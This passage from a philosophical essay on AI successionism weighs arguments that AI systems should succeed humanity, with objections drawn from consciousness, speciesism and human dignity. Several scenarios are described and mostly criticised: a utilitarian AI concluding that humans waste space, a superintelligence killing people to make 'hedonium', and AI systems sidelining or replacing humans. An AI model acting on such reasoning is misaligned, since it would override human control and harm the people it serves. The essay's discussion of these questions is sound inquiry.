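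The Future Beneficence Principle may also not rule out force by itself. It requires that living people lose comparatively little, and almost any loss is small compared with a utopia that lasts for millions of years. Shiller's limits must therefore rest partly on something else, such as the right to reproductive autonomy that he mentions. A utilitarian who recognises no such rights could go further. *Eigenism* (2026) warns that some utilitarians might stand by while economic forces erode human influence, or might even release rogue AI systems to keep humans from controlling the long-term future. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes a powerful utilitarian AI system that concludes that humans take up too much space and energy.

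*Eigenism* tries to resist this conclusion by changing what gives a being moral weight. It argues that well-being has to be connected to a community, and that individuals matter most when they contribute something irreplaceable to it. A billion interchangeable AI systems would then count for much less than their total happiness suggests. But the same rule seems to give little weight to a lonely man with no unusual talents, and most people think he matters as much as anyone else.

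### Three objections that Shiller answers

Some critics think that imperfection makes life better. A violinist may value a concert partly because she could have failed. Shiller accepts that obstacles can give a life meaning, but he thinks it very unlikely that humans happen to have exactly the right amount of misery. Parents do not teach their children to mismanage money so that they will value financial stability more later. If some weakness does improve a life, engineers could build it into artificial creatures, and could even make them mortal or unlucky in love.

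Another objection is that people could improve humans instead of replacing them. Shiller answers that human bodies are hard to repair and that many of our traits come from complicated interactions between genes and environment, so it will probably be easier to build new lives than to fix existing ones. Even a perfected human would need food and space. But this reply depends on how quickly each technology advances. If medicine could achieve the same result two centuries later, humanity would have little reason to disappear, since two centuries is a short delay compared with the future Shiller has in mind.

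A third group of critics compares humans to gorillas and giant pandas, which people want to preserve for the sake of diversity even though their lives may be less valuable than human ones. Shiller replies that artificial creatures could be far more varied than humans and might leave room to return much of the Earth to nature. He also doubts that it is fair to create beings with worse lives just to add variety. But he allows that people could keep a token number of humans in small communities. This is a large concession, because if a few such communities would take almost nothing away from the successors, beneficence gives hardly any reason to end humanity completely. The dispute is then about how many humans there should be.

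Shiller recognises that some readers will treat his conclusion as proof that one of his assumptions is false, and he invites them to say which one. They could deny that artificial minds are possible, or that we could ever know we had created them. They could also hold that something about humans is irreplaceable, or take what he considers the extreme view that we owe future generations very little.

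### Whether anyone is wronged if the successors never exist

Finneron-Burns's reasoning implies that never creating the AI successors does not wrong them. It also does not wrong the human children who live instead, as long as their lives are worth living.

Shiller could point out that the woman in the flooded town has no better complaint, since she too owes her existence to the choice. If the coal policy is wrong anyway, an act can be wrong without making anyone worse off. One reply is that people owe future generations a decent life. The woman could then complain that her ancestors knowingly left her without a safe home, even though she would not have existed otherwise. A child with an ordinary good life would have no such complaint, even if an AI system could have had a better life. This view explains why the coal policy is wrong without implying that people should let successors replace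 them.

But suppose a vaccination programme would give everyone born after 2100 twenty more healthy years, and people today skipped it to save a few dollars each. That seems wrong even if everyone born after 2100 would have a decent life without it. So Shiller is probably right that we have some reason to benefit future generations beyond keeping them out of misery.

Unlike the vaccination programme, replacement would require people to give up having descendants. For someone who wants grandchildren, or who wants her language and religion to continue, that would be a serious loss, and step 4 would be false. Step 4 would be true for the contented last generation in the dying-out case, but they are already doing what Shiller recommends. His argument supports their choice, but it has much less force for people who would have to give up something they care about.

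The comparison with Savulescu's principle has a similar weakness. The couple at the fertility clinic will have a child whichever embryo they choose. Savulescu tells them which of their possible children to select, not to remain childless so that someone else can use the money to create a happier being. Shiller avoids this problem by treating AI systems as our children too, but a couple who had no part in building them might not see them that way.

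Shiller also considers the idea that we must not make the future worse than it would be on its current course, but need not make it better. He doubts that there is any such course when everything depends on what we choose. This may be true of technologies that nobody has invented yet. But humans have always had children, so if anything counts as our current course, continuing to have them does.

### How likely the successors would have to be conscious

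Suppose an average human life scores 50 for well-being, a conscious AI successor's life scores 90, and an unconscious successor's life scores 0 because it feels nothing. If *p* is the probability that the successors are conscious, the AI life that replaces a human one has an expected score of 90 × *p*. This exceeds 50 only if *p* is greater than 50/90, or about 56%. Someone who thought the successors had a 50% chance of being conscious should therefore keep humanity.

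The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If the resources that support one human could support ten AI systems, and we add up well-being across lives, the threshold drops to about 5.6%. It rises if conscious successors might be miserable. If there is a one-in-five chance that their lives would score −50, the average score of a conscious successor is 62, and replacement is better only if the chance of consciousness exceeds about 81%.

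Some philosophers would also dispute the score of 0. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on an article by Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça, considers the idea that knowledge, achievement and satisfied desires are good for a being even if it feels nothing. If those goods were worth 20 points, the threshold would fall to about 43%. The commentary doubts that they would be worth much, and asks how many people would want to live extra years like a sleepwalker, unaware of anything, even if they wrote a great novel in that state.

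Nobody can yet estimate *p* reliably. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) try to weigh the evidence without choosing a single theory of consciousness. Their model combines 13 views and uses 206 indicators, such as whether a system consists mainly of carbon-based molecules and whether it represents itself differently from other things. Experts estimate how likely a system is to have each indicator, except where the answer is obvious. The model then updates the probability of consciousness under each view and averages the results, giving more weight to views that other experts find more plausible.

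Shiller and colleagues found that the evidence counts against the large language models of 2024 being conscious, though far less strongly than it counts against ELIZA, a simple early chatbot. It strongly favours consciousness in chickens. Under some of the 13 views, the evidence even favours consciousness in the language models. The group warns against relying on the exact probabilities, and the language models it studied are now two years old. The results do not show whether a future successor would clear the 56% threshold.

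Uncertainty about whether the successors would be conscious may be a reason to be slow to do anything irreversible. Suppose a human life scores 50, a successor's life scores 90 if the successor is conscious and 0 if it is not, and the chance of consciousness is 60%. Replacing humanity now would have an expected score of 54 per life, slightly more than keeping humanity. But if researchers could settle the question within a century, people could wait and replace humanity only if the successors turned out to be conscious. The expected score after the wait would be 74 per life. Compared with replacing humanity now, waiting would lower the expected score by four points per life for one century and raise it by twenty points per life from then on.

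This calculation assumes that an answer will eventually come. Shiller and colleagues are not optimistic that scientists will agree within the next several years, and scientists may never agree. If they never do, waiting gains nothing, and the decision depends on how much risk to humanity's future people will accept. But if an answer is possible, even someone who accepts Shiller's 2017 argument has a pro tanto duty to delay replacement until it is found.

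### Beings whose interests exceed ours

If we were certain that the successors were conscious, we would face a new problem, because they might matter more than we do. Conklin (2023), in *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?*, discusses AI systems whose interests exceed those of humans in quality or quantity. They might feel more intense pleasure than any human can. They might also think faster, so that a mind running a thousand times as fast as ours would have a thousand years of experience in one calendar year. Or engineers could make a vast number of copies of them.

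If such beings existed, we might have to put their interests ahead of our own, as people often put human interests ahead of animals' interests. Whether we have a duty to create them depends on the moral theory. On a broadly Kantian view, we owe duties only to rational beings who exist or will exist, so we don't owe it to a merely possible being to create it. On a utilitarian view, we have a duty to create superbeneficiaries because they would add so much pleasure to the world, though other considerations might outweigh it.

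Conklin argues that other considerations outweigh this duty. He borrows from philosophers who value human life but think people should have fewer children for a time, because climate change threatens everyone's survival. AI hardware requires metals that are hard to find and extract. It wears out, and people are bad at recycling even glass. Producing and running it contributes to climate change, and floods, fires and power failures can destroy it. A large population of superbeneficiaries would therefore endanger both humans and itself. Conklin concludes that we have an all-things-considered duty not to create them.

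Conklin thinks that a smaller human population could live on renewable resources, while AI systems would eventually run out of the materials they need. This contradicts step 3 of Shiller's argument, which assumes that AI systems would use resources more efficiently than humans. Present-day technology gives Conklin's view some support, but clean power and better recycling could make it obsolete. Conklin's argument therefore supports a delay better than a permanent ban, and Conklin accepts that the duty to stop creating people may itself be temporary.

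According to *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson holds that we are obliged not to create machines to which we would have moral obligations, because they would divert resources from beings who already matter and could lead us to dehumanise real people. A utilitarian might call this an evasion, since it avoids the obligations by ensuring that nobody exists to benefit from them. But we do not usually criticise people for avoiding commitments that they could not keep without neglecting their families. If Bryson is right, people should settle the matter before such machines exist, because afterwards the machines will have moral claims of their own.

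### Successors without replacement

In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that we have reason to create artificial beings for our own sake. He starts from Scheffler's claim that our lives would lose much of their meaning if nobody lived on after us, and infers that we have reason to pursue projects that make it more likely that someone will. He thinks these successors would not have to be biologically human, but would have to perceive the world much as we do, care about similar things and pursue similar plans. Artificial offspring could meet these conditions while being less vulnerable than humans to disease and infirmity, so they might be more likely to survive. Danaher also suggests that creating them might give our lives more meaning than having ordinary children.

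This is a much weaker conclusion than Shiller's. Danaher is concerned with what would make present lives more meaningful, and he says he is not defending an all-things-considered obligation. His argument also doesn't require anyone to stop having children. If the aim is to make sure someone lives on after us, having both human and artificial offspring is safer than relying on either alone.

His argument can even support resistance. An AI system that killed everyone and cared about nothing we value would not provide the human-like future he wants. If building artificial offspring made such a system more likely, it would make that future less likely.

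Lavazza and Vilaça likewise treat AI successors as insurance. They would like humanity to survive, but want successors ready in case a pandemic or runaway climate change kills everyone. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* objects that spending the money and effort on preventing extinction might do more good. It adds that the plan might not work if AI caused the extinction, since a rogue superintelligence could interfere with it.

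The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a way for humans and successors to share the universe. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes what would follow if the right thing to do were simply to maximise pleasure. A superintelligent AI with this goal would turn all available matter into "hedonium," the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so the AI would kill us. Bostrom suggests leaving the Milky Way to humans and other animals and converting the rest of the accessible universe, which would still provide a hundred billion galaxies for hedonium.

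Someone who cared only about maximising pleasure would have to regret setting aside even that one galaxy for humanity, but anyone who also gives some weight to humanity's survival would consider it a very small sacrifice. Shiller wrote about a single crowded planet, where humans and successors compete for the same farmland. If successors could live elsewhere, the third step of his argument would be much weaker.

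### The cosmic argument

Public advocates of succession often rely less on the welfare of future generations than on a story about the universe. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote about the idea in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, regards future machines as our progeny and a more powerful form of ourselves. The computer scientist Richard Sutton also compares AI systems to children, whom parents guide until they become their own beings. Dan Faggella wants a successor as far above humans as humans are above rodents. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* recounts that Google co-founder Larry Page told guests at a party in 2015 that digital life was the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution.

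Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 28 May 2026) reports on an invitation-only symposium about creating a "Worthy Successor," Faggella's term for the kind of AI he wants people to build. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, disagreed with that goal and told the meeting that he wanted AI to be a tool that helped humans flourish. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism, believes that few people want AI to replace humanity but that those who do hold very influential positions.

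If AI systems turn out to have moral status, comparing them to children explains why people should treat them well, but not why the systems should inherit everything. Parents do not usually disinherit one child because another is cleverer. The AI systems would also be the children of a few companies, but they would inherit a world that belongs to everyone. Successionists often reply with a separate argument, that favouring humans is a prejudice like racism.

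Page called digital life both natural and desirable, and the cosmic argument requires a reason to think that what is natural is also desirable. A writer using the name Beff Jezos has tried to provide one from physics. He claims that matter tends to organise itself to capture more energy, and that the universe favours futures in which it does this more effectively. One goal of his movement, effective accelerationism, is to help this process along.

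Even if the physics were right, this would not follow. Bacteria tend to evolve resistance to antibiotics, but doctors have no duty to help them. The fact that things tend to go a certain way does not show that they ought to, unless we add that the trend leads somewhere good. Sutton's claim that succession is inevitable does not supply that premise, since inevitable things can be terrible.

A successionist could add the missing premise by arguing that intelligence is valuable and that the universe is producing more of it. But the argument would then depend entirely on the value of intelligence, and would be just as strong if the universe were producing less of it. The claim that intelligence is valuable is also open to dispute. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* argues that general intelligence may harm the beings that have it, because it enables them to endanger their own existence. The paper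 acknowledges that engineers might be able to build systems that solve problems without creating such dangers.

Most people who value intelligence probably also care about what the intelligent beings are like. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander would want successors to be conscious, distinct individuals with art, philosophy and curiosity. He points out that some of these traits might not appear by themselves. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would still study physics, because that would help it make more, but it might have no use for music.

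Anyone who finds Shiller's second assumption convincing also has a reason to distrust successors that prevail through natural processes or competition. Shiller thinks humans have unsatisfactory lives because evolution selected them for survival and not for happiness. AI systems that took over because they were better at capturing energy or winning market share would have come about through much the same kind of selection, so they might be as badly off as humans are, or feel nothing at all.

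### Why the belief spreads, and why that does not refute it

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggests that the belief that AI should succeed humanity spreads partly because it relieves an uncomfortable conflict. Most people who build advanced AI have heard the arguments that it could escape human control, but they keep building it and want to think of themselves as good. They may also be sad that machines will make their talents obsolete, or afraid of ending up on the losing side of history.

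Successionism removes much of this discomfort by presenting the engineers as heroes who are bringing about a better future. According to Kulveit, people build this view from existing ideas, such as contempt for human cruelty, the campaign against racism, and faith in technological progress. Chatbot characters that claim to be conscious may also spread it by persuading users to protect them and argue for their rights. Kulveit expects the pressure to be greatest among people close to AI development, and to increase as more powerful systems get closer.

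This explanation is plausible, but Kulveit supports it with quotations from prominent successionists and a general theory of how ideas spread, not with surveys that compare AI engineers with other people. Even better evidence for it would not show that successionism is false. A patient may believe that her tumour is benign because she cannot bear the alternative, but only a biopsy can show whether she is right. Kulveit recognises this and says that he is examining why the belief spreads, regardless of whether it is correct.

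If AI engineers would find successionism attractive whether or not it was true, the fact that many of them accept it is poor evidence for it. But the same reasoning applies to their opponents. One reader told Kulveit that someone could write a post like his about belief in the dangers of AI, and Kulveit replied that he had somewhat overlapping concerns about that belief. Shiller thinks that people resist his conclusion because they are attached to their own species. According to Lanier, some successionists believe that a "mind virus" makes people prefer humans to AI.

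Kulveit also raises direct objections in an appendix, including that successionists often defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, and then treat this as support for whatever succession will happen if nobody intervenes. Shiller's argument supports only the modest claim, because it concerns successors that people have carefully designed to have excellent lives and have freely chosen to give way to. It gives no reason to welcome whatever systems emerge from a race between companies.

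## Whether people may, or must, side with their own species

Elon Musk says that Larry Page, the Google co-founder who called digital life a desirable next step in evolution, once called him a "specieist," someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. Musk described the 2015 conversation in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which he had helped to found. In the account reported by Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, Page predicted that AI would bring utopia, and used the word when Musk worried that Page was not taking the risks seriously. In the longer quotation in Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk says he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived.

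This is Musk's side of the quarrel, and he was suing a competitor when he told it. International Business Times UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'*, which relies on reporting by the New York Times, places the argument at Musk's 44th birthday party and says that it ended the friendship. The jury ruled in OpenAI's favour in May, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but the verdict does not settle what Page said eleven years earlier. Whatever his exact words, the charge of speciesism needs an answer, because if it is correct, the wish to keep humanity in place is a prejudice that people ought to get over.

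The philosopher Peter Singer made the word "speciesism" famous in his 1975 book *Animal Liberation*, and credited it to Richard Ryder. The book, as quoted in *Science and Speciesism*, defines it as a bias in favour of the interests of one's own species and against those of other species. Singer was writing about animals on farms and in laboratories. He thought that a pig's pain counts as much as a similar pain in a human, but he did not think that pigs should vote, since they have no interest in voting.

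By this definition, people can be speciesist only towards beings that have interests. Someone who would rather keep humans than an AI system that feels and wants nothing is no more speciesist than someone who would rather keep humans than tractors. Page's charge therefore holds only if future digital life-forms will have interests. We can assume for the sake of argument that they will.

### Williams on the human point of view

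The British philosopher Bernard Williams responded to some philosophers' claim that special concern for human beings is a prejudice similar to racism or sexism in his lecture "The Human Prejudice," published posthumously in 2006. In his own description of the lecture, reproduced in the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, he said that these philosophers can make this attack only by projecting human attitudes onto the universe.

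Singer had drawn on Sidgwick's idea that, from the point of view of the universe, one individual's good is no more important than another's. Williams replied that the universe has no point of view. He thought that the people who once placed humans at the centre of creation and the many who now call humans insignificant specks were making the same mistake, because both imagine a cosmic ranking. Humans are more important *to us* than other creatures are, and Williams saw no higher standpoint from which that could be an error.

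His point applies to some successionists. At the "Worthy Successor" symposium, Vox reports, Dan Faggella contrasted moral hopes tied to 23 chromosomes with "the cosmic questions." Afterwards a researcher from a major AI company told the journalist Sigal Samuel that humans need not survive at all. He said the human spirit would live on in AI systems because they had learned from human writing, and that "on the cosmic level" he was okay with that. Williams would say that no cosmic level exists. The researcher has an unusual human preference, and he owes the rest of us a reason to share it.

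Singer's argument, however, does not need a cosmic point of view. A farmer who sees that his pig is in pain can ask, from his own human point of view, why its pain should count for less than his. Williams agreed that people should care about the suffering of animals, but denied that they had to care about it as much as human suffering. The absence of a cosmic point of view does not by itself show that he was right about that.

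Williams relied more on a thought experiment about aliens. In one version, benevolent and far-sighted visitors study human history and conclude that things will never go well in this part of the universe until they remove us. In another, the visitors have a long record of running peaceful societies and propose to run ours. They would painlessly cure us of our prejudices and any cultural habits that got in the way. Williams asked whether opponents of speciesism would want us to join the visitors on principle, even if we could beat them. He thought only one question was left at that point: "Which side are you on?" He compared humanity's position to that of a people defending its culture against a stronger group that wants to absorb it, and concluded that loyalty to one's species is an ethical idea we already have.

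The aliens who remove us resemble the AI systems in the killing case, and the aliens who manage us resemble those in the sidelining case. But in both versions the aliens act against our wishes. Someone might side with the humans for that reason alone, as she would if one human population did the same to another. To find out whether loyalty to the species makes any difference of its own, we would need a version in which nobody is forced, such as the dying-out case. Williams's question applies much less well there, since the last humans and their AI companions are not on opposing sides.

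*Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), an essay from Speaking of Research, a group that defends animal experiments, questions whether the aliens would be morally superior to us. If science-fiction writers can think of a rule against interfering with less developed civilisations, a wiser and more moral species should be able to as well. Aliens who removed us would then be less moral than Williams supposes. A strict utilitarian would disagree, because she judges a rule of non-interference only by its results. For everyone else, an AI system's readiness to take over against people's will would be evidence that it was not morally superior to us.

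### What separates this loyalty from racism

Singer was not persuaded by Williams's last question, "Which side are you on?" People ask this in wars and ethnic conflicts too, and belonging to a side does not make that side right. A German asked this in 1940 could have answered that he was on the side of whoever was acting justly.

Williams anticipated the comparison with racism. He observed that racists seldom give "he is white" as their whole reason. They add claims about intelligence or character, which do not hold up under honest examination. In his view, "It's a human being" needs no such support. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of university teaching notes, records his example of a person trapped in a burning building. Rescuers who learn that a human being is inside do not ask what else is true of her before they act.

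The philosopher Julian Savulescu, whose principle about choosing embryos Shiller extended to AI, thinks Williams underestimates the similarities. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends Williams against this and two other complaints. One is that Williams relies on internalism about reasons, the disputed theory that a person has a reason to do something only if it connects with what she already cares about. The other is that he ignores how arbitrary species membership is.

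The complaints are clearest in the case of a racist who gives up his false claims about intelligence and says he simply cares more about people of his own race. His preference now has the same form as the one Williams defends, and if internalism is true, he has a reason to act on it. Yet most of us think his attitude is no better than before. A defender of Williams therefore has to explain why caring more about one's own species is acceptable, beyond pointing out that people do.

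History suggests that racial loyalty divides people who could share a society, whereas the idea of common humanity has often brought them together. British abolitionists appealed to that idea, which Singer's followers call a prejudice, when they circulated the image of a kneeling slave with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" This history is a good reason not to treat loyalty to race and loyalty to species as equivalent, though we can learn less from it about a world in which some beings outside the species can also speak up for themselves.

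Imagine that your neighbour of thirty years, who has looked after your children, turns out to come from another planet. She looks human, but her ancestors evolved separately. Few people would conclude that her life now mattered less than that of a stranger across the street. Savulescu seems to be right that species, as a biological fact, matters little here. A shared life is what matters, and we might one day have that with AI systems too. Patrone (2013) notes in *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* that supporters of genetic enhancement tend to see nothing special in being human if "human" only means a member of *Homo sapiens*. Patrone sides with Williams, for whom the word is also an ethical idea.

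Singer's definition also allows some favouritism, because it refers to a bias *against* the interests of others. A mother who buys shoes for her own son shows no bias against other children, but she would if she tripped his rivals at the school races. People who keep the Earth for humanity rather than hand it to successors that nobody has built yet look more like the mother buying shoes, because nobody exists whose interests they are overriding.

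### Whether the less intelligent should make way

Richard Sutton considers succession to AI inevitable. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes his view that the machines may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist. Samuel, by contrast, writes in her Vox article that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us."

The disagreement looks different when both groups are human. Suppose the people of a mountain valley are, on average, less intelligent than the people of the coast. The coastal people could make better use of the valley and plan to move in, which will force the valley people to leave or stop having children. Hardly anyone thinks the valley people ought to accept this, even if they are bound to lose.

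Anyone who wants humanity to accept displacement by AI has to explain why intelligence should count for so much between species when it counts for nothing between the coast and the valley. They could answer that the gap in intelligence might be vastly greater, or that the successors might have far better lives, as Shiller argues. But these answers rest on something other than intelligence or inevitability, so the successionist has to defend that instead.

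Samuel's premise also proves less than it seems to. The valley people are valuable to themselves, but so are the coastal people. If all value is value to someone, each group has its own reasons, and nothing yet shows that the invaders are in the wrong. Most of us would say that the valley people have a claim to their homes and families, and that the invaders must respect it whether or not they value the valley people. This claim holds against everyone and does not depend on loyalty. It makes replacement wrong in the killing case, but it has no obvious bearing on the dying-out case, where nobody drives anyone out.

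### Preferring one's own kind

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery defends loyalty to one's own species directly. She grants that a theory on which only biological humans have value would be hard to justify, but says her opposition to succession never depended on one, because she simply prefers her own kind. She would not agree to have her relatives killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she feels much the same about humanity. She complains that successionists not only call the end of humanity unavoidable but also want people to welcome it, and so deny that this preference counts at all.

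She would accept a future in which humans gradually became something else, as our ape ancestors did, if each generation came from the one before and approved of the next. She contrasts this with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat. The llamas slowly become intelligent and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees, and take over the planet. The llamas may be admirable, but they are not the chimpanzees' descendants. On this view, merging with AI can be acceptable, but being replaced by successors that engineers build from scratch is not, because they would not descend from us.

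Panickssery's condition about approval is harder to apply than it looks. One reader told her that in 2010 he would have been horrified by the man he had become by 2025, and that he had resisted the changes for months, although he now endorses them. The same could happen across generations. The woman who had an implant after her stroke approves of her son, and he approves of his daughter, but the woman might be appalled by her granddaughter, who has never had a body. Panickssery is unsure whether she would agree to turn into her remote descendant one gene at a time, even if she could reflect on every step.

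Panickssery describes the preference for our own species as hardwired by biology. Another reader answered that he is also hardwired to want to hurt people who oppose him, but works hard not to. Defenders of the preference can reply that the urge to hurt opponents wrecks other things we care about, while loyalty to our own kind mostly does not. But then the preference is justified because it survives reflection, and its biological origin adds no support.

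It is also unclear how far the preference extends. Panickssery knows her relatives, but she will never meet anyone born 10,000 years from now. Some people say they feel no closer to the humans of that time than to an AI civilisation. If they are sincere, her argument gives them no reason to change their minds. She accepts something like this, saying it would be odd to tell someone else to prefer her family to their own. She expects people to agree that everyone may prefer their own family, and that they would like the species to continue.

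Another critic of successionism argued that people may hold goals and defend their part of the universe without justifying either in objective terms. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that this amounts to "might makes right." By the same reasoning, the founders of AI companies could pursue their own goals and build successors without justifying themselves to anyone. The successors could then claim the whole universe as their territory, and humans could appeal only to having been there first and, for the moment, holding the power. If the critic instead named whatever makes human lives valuable, AI systems might turn out to have more of it.

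Partiality normally comes with limits, which the first half of this dilemma leaves out. A father may spend his savings on his daughter's schooling when the money would do more good elsewhere, but he may not steal his neighbour's savings to pay for it. The same is true of other fathers. If humans may favour their own kind in this way, AI systems with interests may favour theirs, but neither may seize what belongs to the other. For the same reason, the founders may not risk eight billion lives on a project they love.

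These limits cannot come from partiality, since they restrict when people may favour their own. They also leave a gap because, as the same reader pointed out, humans could gradually lose control of the world without anyone violating a property right. In the sidelining case, AI-run firms might win every customer fairly. Partiality allows the retired bus driver to buy her bread from a human baker and to vote for human judges, but it does not show that neighbours who choose the cheaper loaf treat her unjustly.

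### Cohen on keeping what already exists

The second half of the dilemma assumes that once we know what makes something valuable, we must prefer whatever has more of it. The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen rejected that assumption in "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011). He defended a bias in favour of valuable things that already exist, though he had no wish to preserve injustice.

Cohen distinguished two ways of valuing things. We value some things because of their connection with us. He had used the same misshapen pencil eraser since his first years as a lecturer, and he would have hated to lose it even if someone had offered him an exact copy. We value other things as the particular things they are, whoever they belong to. Someone who loves a painting in this way does not see it as a container for a certain amount of beauty. If she did, she should be willing to burn it to make room for a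 slightly more beautiful one.

A dispute among bloggers about forests illustrates the difference. A critic of successionism imagined a salesman who offers to replace a wood with plastic plants and drones that have more of everything people like about trees and birds. A reader replied that he could easily imagine a better forest than the real ones, with no mosquitoes and with climbable trees as tall as redwoods that grew peaches and walnuts. He would be happy to see it replace many existing forests, though not all. On Cohen's view, there would still be a reason to leave the old wood standing even if the reader is right that the new forest would be better.

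Applied to humanity, this leads to much the same conclusion as Frick's view that humanity has final value. It also avoids the comparison with racism, because if humanity is worth keeping as a particular valuable thing, the reason does not depend on its being *our* species. A visiting alien would have the same reason to preserve humans as humans have to preserve blue whales.

This reason is not decisive. Cohen allowed that a large enough improvement can justify a loss, and he gave no way to measure either. His bias toward what already exists would also count against destroying AI successors once they exist and are valuable themselves, so the reason is strongest before anyone builds them. In the dying-out case, it gives the last generation a reason to have children, but hardly one strong enough to make it wrong for a particular woman to refuse. In the merging case, much depends on whether humanity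 is more like a painting, which does not survive repainting, or like an old college, which can change its buildings, statutes and all its members and remain the same college.

### When partiality becomes a duty

If people are only permitted to side with humanity, the bus driver may campaign to get the courts back or stay at home. Panickssery's preference does not oblige her to campaign either, since she may not share it. Someone who thinks she *must* resist has to show either that she would be failing a particular person if she didn't, or that some requirement applies to her whatever she prefers.

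Relationships can give people a duty to favour some over others. Parents who let their child go hungry do wrong, even if the food would have done slightly more good elsewhere. Samuel Scheffler argued in a 1997 essay that valuing a relationship for its own sake requires seeing the other person as having a special claim on you when they are in need. If you see no more reason to visit a close friend in hospital than to visit a stranger, you do not really value the friendship.

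Belonging to the same species may be too weak a connection to count as a relationship. A fisherman in Peru and a dentist in Norway have never met and may never affect each other, whereas citizens of one country at least pay taxes to the same government and live under the same laws. One could answer that all humans depend on each other's work and have inherited languages, crops and medicines from the same past. These ties may be enough to support a duty to rescue a stranger when doing so takes little sacrifice, but most people accept that duty without appealing to relationships.

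A duty to resist can rest on relationships with particular people rather than with the whole species. Nearly everyone has parents, children, friends or neighbours, and in the killing case all of them would die. The engineer who suspects her employer is building such a system owes it to her father, among others, not to help. Since almost every living person matters to somebody in this way, these separate duties would together protect nearly all of humanity, as well as the neighbour from another planet.

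In the sidelining case, relationships give people a duty to stand up for those close to them who are losing something important. The duty is stronger the more the loss matters to those losing it, and the bus driver's brother may not care who runs the courts. In the dying-out case, nobody has a relationship with children who will never be conceived, but the last people do have close ties to their AI companions. If relationships create duties, the last people may have some duties to their successors. In the merging case, a mother whose son wants to replace half of his brain may owe him a frank conversation, but she probably does not owe it to humanity to stop him.

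### Leo XIV on the duty to remain human

An argument from dignity would provide a requirement that binds everyone, whatever their ties. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical, a formal letter on the Church's teaching, that deals at length with AI. Samuel quotes a sentence in which the Pope warns that new forms of dehumanisation threaten human dignity and concludes that "ours is the pressing duty to remain profoundly human."

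In a part of *Magnifica Humanitas* headed "What must not be lost," Leo XIV (2026) treats transhumanism and posthumanism as narratives that underlie the technology. Transhumanists want to use technology to improve the human species, by greatly extending lives or copying minds onto computers. Posthumanists want descendants that leave humanity behind altogether. Leo XIV answers both with "the limit, the heart, the grandeur of the human person," and with an authentic "more than human," which he connects with grace, the help that Christians believe God gives freely. On this view, people can rise above their present condition, but implants are the wrong way to do it.

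Together with the Catholic teaching that humans are made in God's image, the argument can be set out roughly as follows:

1. Every human being has a dignity that does not depend on intelligence, usefulness or any other ability.
2. Nobody may treat a being with this dignity as something to discard or supersede.
3. Some ways of building and using AI treat people like that.
4. Therefore people must refuse to take part in them, and must protect others from them.

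The first premise rules out Sutton's kind of reasoning, because a more intelligent successor would not outrank anyone. Those who do not believe in God will want another basis for the premise. Followers of Immanuel Kant find one in the capacity to reason and act on moral principles. But an AI system might also have that capacity, and would then have the same dignity. On this argument, it would still be wrong to discard human beings, but they would not have priority over such a system.

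Samuel reads the Pope as accepting technology that cures disease and rejecting technology that enhances the species. She objects that "human" has never been a fixed category. Farming, for example, changed our diet, which reshaped our jaws. This is a problem for anyone who wants to ban enhancement by pointing to what humans are like now, but it does not affect the first premise, because the change in our jaws did not reduce our dignity.

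The duty to remain profoundly human could concern how people behave or whether the species survives, and either is possible without the other. A nurse who sits with the dying during the last week of the killing case remains profoundly human, although the species is about to end. A population that survived for a million years but left its old people to machines because visiting them was tedious would have failed to remain so. The sentence Samuel quotes fits conduct better, because dehumanisation is something people do to each other and to themselves. A single person can also fulfil a duty about conduct, but cannot keep the species going alone.

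Conduct of this kind still includes a good deal of resistance. Anyone who must protect the dignity of others has to oppose a project that would kill them. The encyclical's social principles, which include solidarity and subsidiarity, extend the duty to the sidelining case. Subsidiarity holds that higher authorities should not take over what people and small communities can do for themselves, and AI systems that ran the courts and the power grid against a majority vote would plainly violate it. Leo XIV disagrees with Panickssery about the merging case. She could accept a slow change that every generation approved of, but he criticizes transhumanism for the wish to outgrow human limits, however slowly people pursue it.

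Human dignity alone does not establish a duty to keep the species from dying out. The Catholic Church honours celibacy in its priests and nuns, so it cannot hold that every individual has to have children, and a generation that freely had none would not have discarded anybody. A Catholic could add that God wants humanity to continue, and that a whole generation may not forgo children even though any one of its members may. The duty to preserve the species would then rest on a belief about God's purposes.

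## Whether humanity has a right to a say

People could object to replacement even if it went well, because nobody had asked them. Suppose a surgeon who is taking out a patient's appendix notices a slow-growing tumour on her kidney. He could wake her and discuss it, but he removes the kidney straight away and adds ten years to her life. She may be grateful to him and still complain that the decision was hers. The same complaint about AI has four steps:

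1. People have a right to a say in any decision that puts their basic interests at grave and irreversible risk.
2. Building AI that could replace humanity puts everyone's basic interests at such risk.
3. No existing procedure gives everyone a say in whether to build it.
4. Therefore building it wrongs people, even if it turns out well.

This conclusion does not imply that replacement itself is wrong. A successionist could accept it and try to persuade people to agree to replacement. The conclusion also leaves open what counts as having a say, which might mean speaking at a hearing, voting, or having the power to block the decision.

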